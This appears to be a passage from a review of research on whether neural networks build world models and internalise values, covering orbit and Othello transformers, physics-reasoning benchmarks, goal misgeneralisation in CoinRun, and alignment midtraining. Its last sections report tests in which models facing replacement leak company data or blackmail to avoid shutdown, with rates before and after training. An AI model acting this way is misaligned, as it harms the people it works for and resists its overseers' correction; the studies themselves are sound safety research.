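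The coin-toss labels are also an odd test of whether a network represents the board. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, whereas most useful facts about a board change little when one disc changes. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar boards the same answer, which lowers its score for distinguishing states. Pretraining lowered the Othello transformer's score for distinguishing states from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its score for respecting states almost unchanged.

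Yet pretraining clearly helped the transformer with more natural questions. It predicted which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that learned the task without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues point out that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. The scores are therefore informative about transfer, but a low score doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the board, especially since researchers had used probes and edits to find a board representation in Othello-GPT.

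### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit experiment failed because of three choices Vafa and colleagues made in setting up the training.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, every token has its own list of random numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

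Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released. The best linear probe on its token lists accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. When they used this probe to draw a circular orbit, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances, and therefore can't calculate gravity.

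They then trained small transformers on sine waves to see what helps a map emerge. With V bins and D training tokens, the share of the variation that the probe missed was roughly:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually made little difference, but cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the map. However, very wide bins make predictions less precise.

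### Errors that accumulate

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. The network uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction, so a small early error can send the predicted planet into the Sun or out of the solar system. Bins limit this problem by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

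Liu and colleagues added random noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, bins could do better when there was a lot of data, as in the original experiment.

### Kepler or Newton inside the network

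Even with these two changes, the network did not learn to represent forces precisely, because its input included too many past positions.

Newton's laws need only the two most recent positions to predict the next one, if the time step Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, the acceleration towards the star is 1/r², and Δt is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity changes this by (−0.040, 0), which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

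Kepler's method uses a longer history. It fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. Both methods predict ordinary orbits well, so Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find which one a network had learned. For Newton's method, they looked for the size of the force and its horizontal and vertical components. For Kepler's method, they looked for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the point on the orbit closest to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits.

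The table shows how much of the variation in these quantities the probes accounted for, where 1 means all of it:

| Past positions the network could see | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with histories between these two lengths became steadily more Keplerian as the history grew. Longer histories also made the predicted orbits more accurate, because an error in one position has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many positions. Training that rewards only accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's method in this setting.

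Part of the evidence for Newton's method follows from the task itself. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore read the components of the force from any network that stores its two inputs and predicts the next position accurately. The size of the force is more informative, because it is not a weighted sum of positions.

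Liu and colleagues did not edit the network's representations of forces or ellipses, so we don't know whether the network uses them. If it uses the force, halving the represented force should halve the planet's deviation from a straight line.

Liu and colleagues also used a much simpler simulation than the original. Each system had one planet, and every star had the same mass. Two positions are enough only because the star's mass never varies. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, it ranged from half to five times the Sun's, so the network would have needed at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulled. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would learn a force law from a few examples.

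### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, offer a different explanation: fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and measured how well several methods predicted forces in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions alone | 0.45 |
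| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers represented speed and distance less well but still represented mass. Internò and colleagues link this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the pretraining data included many masses. The narrow data may explain part of the gap, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning always erases such knowledge.

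Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. All the networks predicted supernova simulations poorly, and no linear probe on an unchanged network had a correlation above about 0.2 with the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during the test.

These results weaken one part of the argument about bins. Liu and colleagues write in the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that the right model is impossible to learn without simple built-in assumptions such as smoothness. But Internò and colleagues found a fairly good representation of force in a network without the proposed changes. A poor map at the input may matter less if later layers can improve it.

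The results do less to refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether a network relies on Newtonian state when it learns something new. A network could represent the force and still fail that test. If a little fine-tuning makes the representation useless, the network is not much like a physicist who can apply Newton's law to a new problem.

### A different model from the one tested

The inductive bias probe compares a network with one particular world model, which the researchers must choose in advance. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A low score can mean that the network relies on shortcuts or that it has a good model with different variables.

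The Keplerian network represents the shape of the orbit and predicts how the planet moves along it, so it plausibly has a world model in the sense used here, though it resembles an orrery more than a gravity simulator. Liu and colleagues compare this kind of curve-fitting to memorising the training distribution, but an ellipse is a real regularity that also holds for orbits the network has never seen.

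A network can also learn only part of such a regularity. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, trained a transformer on objects moving in circles. At first its predictions followed the correct path. Later, the predicted object stayed roughly on the circle but jumped between different points. The network seems to have learned that the radius is constant, but not to have reliably learned how the object moves.

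The orbit studies also show why a model's failure on a test is weak evidence about what its architecture can represent. Both studies used transformers, but what the networks represented depended on how they received positions and how many past positions they could use. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the original study tested whether AI models had made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they could. Training transformers differently can show that they are able to represent forces without contradicting the finding that a particular transformer did not use them.

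Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. A good test would be a sudden push that moves a planet into a new orbit. A network that uses only two positions should predict the new orbit correctly once both come from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would probably make errors for much longer, because most of those positions would still come from the old orbit. Neither network would be likely to predict orbits around a heavier star, because all the stars in their training data had the same mass.

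## Giving language models physical problems with misleading cues

Pulleys let a person lift a heavy load with less force by pulling the rope over a longer distance. The mechanical advantage measures how much they help:

mechanical advantage = length of rope pulled / height the load rises

With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls 2 metres of rope to raise the load by 1 metre, and needs only half the force if there is no friction.

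In a simple system with one rope, the mechanical advantage equals the number of rope segments that hold up the load. Builders add pulleys to get more of these segments, so systems with more pulleys tend to have a larger mechanical advantage. But a pulley on the ceiling may only change the direction of the rope. If a load hangs from one pulley, with a segment of rope on each side, the mechanical advantage is 2. It is still 2 if the rope then runs over a second pulley, on the ceiling, so that the person can pull down instead of up, or if a third pulley is added on the ceiling.

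Psychologists had long used pulley problems to study how people reason about machines. Robertson and Wolff (2025) adapted these problems for language models in *LLM world models are mental*.

### Three comparisons with pulleys

The first study used two systems for each mechanical advantage from 1 to 5, and three variants of each system that differed in the number of pulleys that only redirected the rope. Varying the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness produced 810 diagrams. The models received the code that draws each diagram, not an image. Decoy parts kept the code about the same length for every diagram.

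GPT-4o got 26.1% of its answers right, and the other three models got 23–24%. Always giving the same number from 1 to 5 would be right 20% of the time. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, but the number of pulleys predicted the estimates best. When the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still clearly rose with the true mechanical advantage.

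Ceiling height and rope thickness had no detectable effect. The result is therefore evidence against random guessing and against reliance on several irrelevant cues, but we would expect the same result from models that mostly count pulleys.

In the second study, Robertson and Wolff made counting useless by pairing each working system with a scrambled one that had the same number of pulleys and lines of code but randomly placed parts. The models had to choose the system with the greater mechanical advantage. Their average F1 was 0.80, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. The models must have used something about the arrangement of the parts, though perhaps only that one diagram was disordered. Their explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. In one case, GPT-4 said that the working system had more pulleys,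 although both had three.

In the third study, the parts of the non-working systems were now connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the load. GPT-4o chose the working system 55% of the time, with an F1 of 0.46, and Claude 3 Opus chose it 46% of the time. GPT-4o did not tend to get the same pair right when the two systems swapped sides, so its slightly above-chance score was probably luck.

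*LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), an earlier conference abstract that covers only the first two studies, concluded that language models may build hidden world models. The third study makes that conclusion much harder to defend for anything more detailed than a rough layout, but it doesn't show where the language models went wrong. They had to work out from lists of coordinates which parts touched, and could have failed at that step even if they understood pulleys.

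These models date from 2023 and 2024, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length before answering, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer models showed a similar weakness. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) reports that the best models solved 57.6% of its problems, and that their most common mistake was to produce geometry that looked plausible locally but broke a constraint on the whole arrangement.

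### Ordinary physics problems are no longer a good test

Newer models solve most textbook and even research-level physics problems that have a definite answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. Most of the apparent mistakes came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 32%, but it scored 87.5% on the problems that remained after the physicists checked and repaired them.

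Some of the remaining errors resemble shortcuts. In all four attempts at a problem about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6 Sol used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the fragments would land. The rule applies to the positions of all the fragments at one moment, but the fragments could land at different times. The model could evidently use the rule, but it did not check whether the rule applied.

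*FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on spatial questions about real scenes, while people did better than every base model on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, human accuracy is no longer the upper limit for such tasks.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? Most chatbots said to walk. They based their answer on the short distance and overlooked that the car has to be there too.

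A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or it may simply favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore also ask questions without the hidden condition. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions, differing by only a few words, and calculated:

selectivity = P(chooses "drive" | car needed) − P(chooses "drive" | car not needed)

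Here "drive" stands for whichever option the hidden condition requires. A model that always chooses "drive" correctly answers every question of the original kind but has a selectivity of 0.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
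| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the original kind of question but ranked fourth of ten models in selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which their raters agreed.

The strongest models were thus close to people overall, but many models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination. On average, they chose correctly 73% of the time in such cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose the correct answer, "drive", only 46% of the time.

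Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with downloadable weights. They measured how strongly each model preferred walking, both to the car wash and to a coffee shop. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict requirement would choose to drive to the car wash at every distance. In fact, every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations:

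preference(car wash, distance) ≈ preference(coffee shop, distance) + shift

The shift was always towards driving, but for six models it was too small to outweigh a short distance. They wrongly chose to walk until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B made much the same trade-off, but it always chose correctly to drive because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. On a scale where negative numbers mean driving, its preference was 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, and a shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6.

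This is good evidence that the models weighed the car's presence against the distance. It doesn't show that they failed to represent where the car was, because a network can represent a fact and give it too little weight. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning in this experiment.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 1,145 impossible tasks containing numbers that invite a calculation, such as planning how to carry water with a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined the task in only 54.8% of cases. The researchers deliberately selected questions that made a model fail, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. More informatively, models could often supply the missing common sense when the researchers asked about it without the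 original task. Models also sometimes failed after noticing the problem. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 pointed out that the task was impossible and then went ahead with it anyway.

### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

In one riddle, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food that is 15 metres away, because the other end of the rope is loose. If the rope is instead tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away, the horse can simply walk over and eat.

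In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 30 such pairs to nine models and 100 people. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people answered 50.5% and 80.5% correctly. Nearly all the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they could recite, and less likely to solve its altered version. A general difficulty with riddles would not produce this pattern, so the wording probably triggered a remembered solution.

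However, none of the nine models used extended reasoning, the long written working that many current models produce before they answer. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that switching it on raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on one classical mechanics question from 7% to 90%. On another question, the models tended to choose the same wrong option, while physics students spread their mistakes over several. As in Siegler's balance-beam tests, the pattern suggests that the models shared a particular wrong approach.

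*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that performance fell by over 20% on average when well-known probability puzzles were disguised. Models without active reasoning did worst. In a version of the Monty Hall problem where switching doors was wrong, several models still gave the famous answer that the contestant should switch.

Models can still have difficulty with altered problems when they use reasoning. *GIM* (2026) includes a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle with a weight limit and a dove that provides lift. Four leading models at their highest reasoning settings earned an average of 80% of the marks. One puzzle is weak evidence about altered problems in general, and we would need the models' average score on the original puzzle to know how much the changes affected their performance.

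The amount by which misleading cues now reduce performance varies between tests. Performance fell by 34 percentage points when models answered riddles without extended reasoning, but the best models did about as well as people on paired questions about hidden conditions.

### Changing the laws of physics

A model can't rely on remembered answers if the physical laws are new. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described events in three unfamiliar worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to infer the rules, write them in a usable form and predict new events. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so objects stop as soon as nothing pushes them. Another follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

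Each model attempted each world five times. Six of the 15 attempts passed in the first world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. These figures understate what the models worked out, because one mistake at any stage meant failure. In the first world, three of GPT-5.5's attempts failed only because its rules were poorly organised.

The numerical predictions in Decay World are more revealing. Of 60 predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. None had the wrong direction. Zhang found that the models most often went wrong by assuming that energy was what decayed, then calculating the other quantities from it. For example, a spring that starts with a 10 cm swing should have this swing after 100 seconds:

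10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy shrank by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5%:

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 cm

Calculating with energy is a sound method in the real world, so such a mistake looks more like a good model of our world applied where it doesn't hold than a sign that the language model has no physics beyond surface cues. The test can't fully separate these two possibilities, because language models may have memorised the standard formulas without connecting them into a world model.

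### When the model of the world is on the page

Written reasoning lets a language model do a long calculation in short steps. To follow the walker on three squares, the model can write down the walker's square after every move and read it back before the next. The text holds the state, so the network only has to use its own rule to compute one move at a time.

If such a system gets a long walk right, we know that the whole system can construct and update the state, but not whether the network would have represented the same state without writing. A probe of its activations before it starts to write might not find the state, even if the final answer is reliable. Researchers can also intervene on the text, for example by changing a written "2" to a "3" and checking whether the later moves follow from the new square. Without such a test, we can't assume that the text produced the answer. GLM-5.1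 tends to point out a problem and proceed anyway, which shows that even a correct statement can have little effect on what follows.

Calling a simulator moves still more of the computation outside the network. In *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning with a program that generates a video of what would happen next. With Gemini 3 Pro as the main model, the video improved accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions about how a flowing liquid would behave if something were different. Written reasoning did better on questions about the properties of objects, by as much as 27 points for bouncing balls.

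The researchers then trained a small network to choose between the two methods, much as people seem to switch between simulation and rules in balance-beam problems. The network sent 48% of the "what if" questions to the simulator, but only 28% of the questions about properties. The combined system had the best average accuracy. Its success is evidence about how well the parts work together. The video generator may itself rely on shortcuts.

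### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that a system has to learn by playing. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as success and plan how to achieve it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring compares how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

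*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The low scores in March therefore did not show a lasting limit on what language models can do.

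Such a score is much better evidence of model-building than a high score on familiar physics problems. A player that reaches an unstated goal in few moves must have learned something about how its actions change the game, since stored answers help little in a game it has never seen. This argument depends on the games being new. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the benchmark's designers treat its 25 public games as an easier demonstration set and keep others private for claims about generalisation.

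We cannot tell from the score where the model of the game is or how complete it is. A player might track the game in its activations, keep written notes, or write a program that simulates the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes an agent that writes such a program and can run, test and edit it and use it to plan. The program represents the game's state and how it changes, so the system as a whole has a world model in the sense used here. The program is also far easier to inspect than a network's activations, but it provides little evidence about whether the network that wrote it contains a similar model. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also shows that the set-up around a network can greatly affect the score.

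A player can also win with a partial model. *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that adding a program-based world model greatly improved a comparatively weak language model on these games. The system checks its program by replaying past events. A simple list of those events would also pass this check, and the paper acknowledges that a program can pass and still be wrong about objects the player has never visited. A more direct test would stop the game and ask the player what would happen after several actions it had not tried, including some that don't help it win.

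## Separating a value from a feature that always accompanied it

Suppose developers train an assistant on pairs of answers, and in every pair they approve an honest, polite answer and reject a false, blunt one. The assistant may learn to prefer honest answers, or it may learn only to prefer polite ones. Politeness here is a surface correlate of honesty, meaning a feature such as wording, topic or setting that accompanied the valued behaviour in training but is not what makes that behaviour good.

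More pairs of the same kind can't show which preference the assistant learned. A test has to break the link:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice based on honesty | Choice based on politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Honest and polite | False and blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Test | Honest and blunt | False and polite | 1 | 2 |

This is the same design as the towers that kept their shape while the heavy blocks changed.

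### What it means to internalise a value

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who defined values as standards that guide action and noted that they are most apparent when challenged. The paper formalizes a value as a function that picks one action in each situation. Under this definition, honesty and politeness are two functions that agree on every training pair but disagree on the test pair.

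Here, a model has internalised a value if it represents what makes an act good according to that value, uses this to decide what to do, and does both in new cases, including cases where a surface correlate would lead to a different choice or where acting on the value requires giving something up. These conditions correspond to the three questions about world models, namely whether a system represents the state, uses it, and generalises.

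The comparison with physics has limits, though. Everyone can see whether a tower falls, but people disagree about whether a kind lie is wrong, and no observation will settle the matter. An examiner who marks a moral answer as wrong may have found a flaw in the model, or may just disagree with it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by spelling out one value and testing whether the model follows it, although the test won't show whether the value is a good one.

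A model can also know what is right without being motivated to do it. When the taxi models had a good map and still made illegal turns, their computation had gone wrong. A model that can explain honesty perfectly may deceive someone without any such fault, because another goal outweighs honesty. Questions about right and wrong therefore test only part of what matters, and the examiner must also observe the model's behavior.

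### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early example of this problem comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

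When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward in training.

The success rate alone can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. But an agent can run into a coin by accident, and the baseline agent in that comparison got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

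Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out what the agent had learned instead. "Move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the training levels equally well, so they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different surface features that accompanied the same reward.

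In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with both goals.

The agent was much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels separated the two goals by placing the coin randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that it was enough to place coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. But a maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

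### Predicting what a stranger will choose

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to language models. Its 11 "deep values" were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as avoiding harm and repairing past errors, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and universalism. For the "shallow preferences", GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers kept 20 pairs that human raters judged to be shallow, relevant in many settings, and about equally attractive on both sides.

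Each problem combines two values with two opposite preferences in one of eight areas of work. In one legal example, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts:

- One tool tries to avoid harming the people involved and adapts to the user, but may leave past errors uncorrected.
- The other corrects its past errors but sticks to fixed methods.

The user consistently prefers the harmless, adaptive kind of tool. The test question then swaps the styles, so the user must choose between a harmless tool with fixed methods and an error-correcting tool that adapts. A model should predict the first choice if it has inferred that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it has inferred that the user likes adaptive tools.

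The researchers made 400 such combinations. Models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples of the user's choices before each test question. Each combination had ten questions for each number of examples, for a total of 12,000. The score is the share of answers that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. The table also shows scores on a smaller set of 1,302 questions, where the researchers either asked the model for a 50-word rationale before its answer or told it to follow the user's underlying values and not the shallow preferences.

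| Model | Told to follow the value | Standard question | With a written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
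| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Larger models did not do better. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models of the same family, and the average difference was only 0.07. Written rationales lowered the scores, apparently because they often focused on the surface features. The value being tested mattered more. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, but did worst with fidelity and self-improvement.

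### What the score measures

Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models generalise shallow preferences rather than deep values. But the examples support both readings equally, and Bayes' rule shows what follows from that:

P(value | examples) / P(feature | examples) = [P(value) / P(feature)] × [P(examples | value) / P(examples | feature)]

If both readings predict the user's choices equally well, the last ratio is 1, no matter how many examples there are. The prediction then depends entirely on how plausible each reading was before the examples. The results fit this, because the score was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with both 20 and 40.

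A score below 0.5 is therefore not necessarily an error, since someone who has watched a stranger choose adaptive software 40 times might sensibly guess that the stranger likes adaptive software. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. Their checks with people don't provide a human score for comparison, because the researchers told participants which values were involved.

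The benchmark's questions are also about other people's choices, so the score measures a model's default guess about others rather than what the model itself values. A model may predict that a user will pick the adaptive tool and still put avoiding harm first in its own decisions.

The result with explicit instructions is more informative because the instruction specifies which kind of reason to follow. A model that tried to follow it but could not identify the user's value would have to guess and score about 0.5. The average of 0.33 suggests that the models kept relying on the surface feature or mistook it for the value. When told the values, the models could connect them to choices with 95% accuracy, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from examples. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

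### The same examples with different reasons

To learn about a model's own values, researchers have to train it on ambiguous examples and see how it behaves afterwards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varying the reasons given for the behaviour in the model's earlier training. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it used artificial documents that discuss the spec.

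The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explains them as a preference for affordable things, and the other as a preference for American things. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

The copies generalised differently. The copy trained on the documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Since the fine-tuning examples were the same, the documents must have caused the difference.

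The documents could have caused it in two ways, however. They might have changed what the model learned from the cheese examples, or they might have made it favour cheap or American things regardless of the examples. The second is quite possible, since narrow training can have broad effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separate the two by training models with and without each ingredient and calculating:

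interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly the model shows the value. As a made-up example, let T be how often the model chooses the affordable item, and suppose it is 50% with neither ingredient, 55% with only the cheese examples and 60% with only the documents. If the two effects add up, T should be 65% with both. If it is 75%, the interaction is 10 percentage points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the examples.

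Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, which gave 12 interactions. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. For the Llama model, the interaction was 16 points for American things and −4 for affordability, which was within the margin of error. The repetition was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used one training run per condition instead of the original four. The results suggest that stated reasons can steer what a model learns from examples, but not reliably in small models.

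### When acting on the value has a cost

Li and colleagues also tested a harder case, with more at stake for the model than cheese preferences. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, so the test was very different from the training.

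| | Before this training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful behaviour. With much more fine-tuning data, the middle method caught up on Qwen3-32B, so explanations may mainly reduce how many examples a model needs.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reasons themselves. The researchers compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations, and a third added detailed subrules instead, making it as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its rules to excuse a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

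In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) included the assistant's reasons in the training examples. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of test scenarios such as blackmail and sabotage. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar options only reduced this to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant still turned down the unethical option every time, but it discussed its values more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and the result held when the datasets were the same size.

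A smaller, very different dataset worked equally well. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. This comparison is less clean than the other one because rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

These results count against the idea that Claude learned only to avoid familiar scenarios, since advising a user is very different from being tempted to blackmail someone. Kutasov and colleagues also ask whether a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging but not decisive, because training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave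 different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

### Does the effect last?

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result for a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another trained on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but after training in reasoning, they did about equally well on most realistic conversations and agent tasks.

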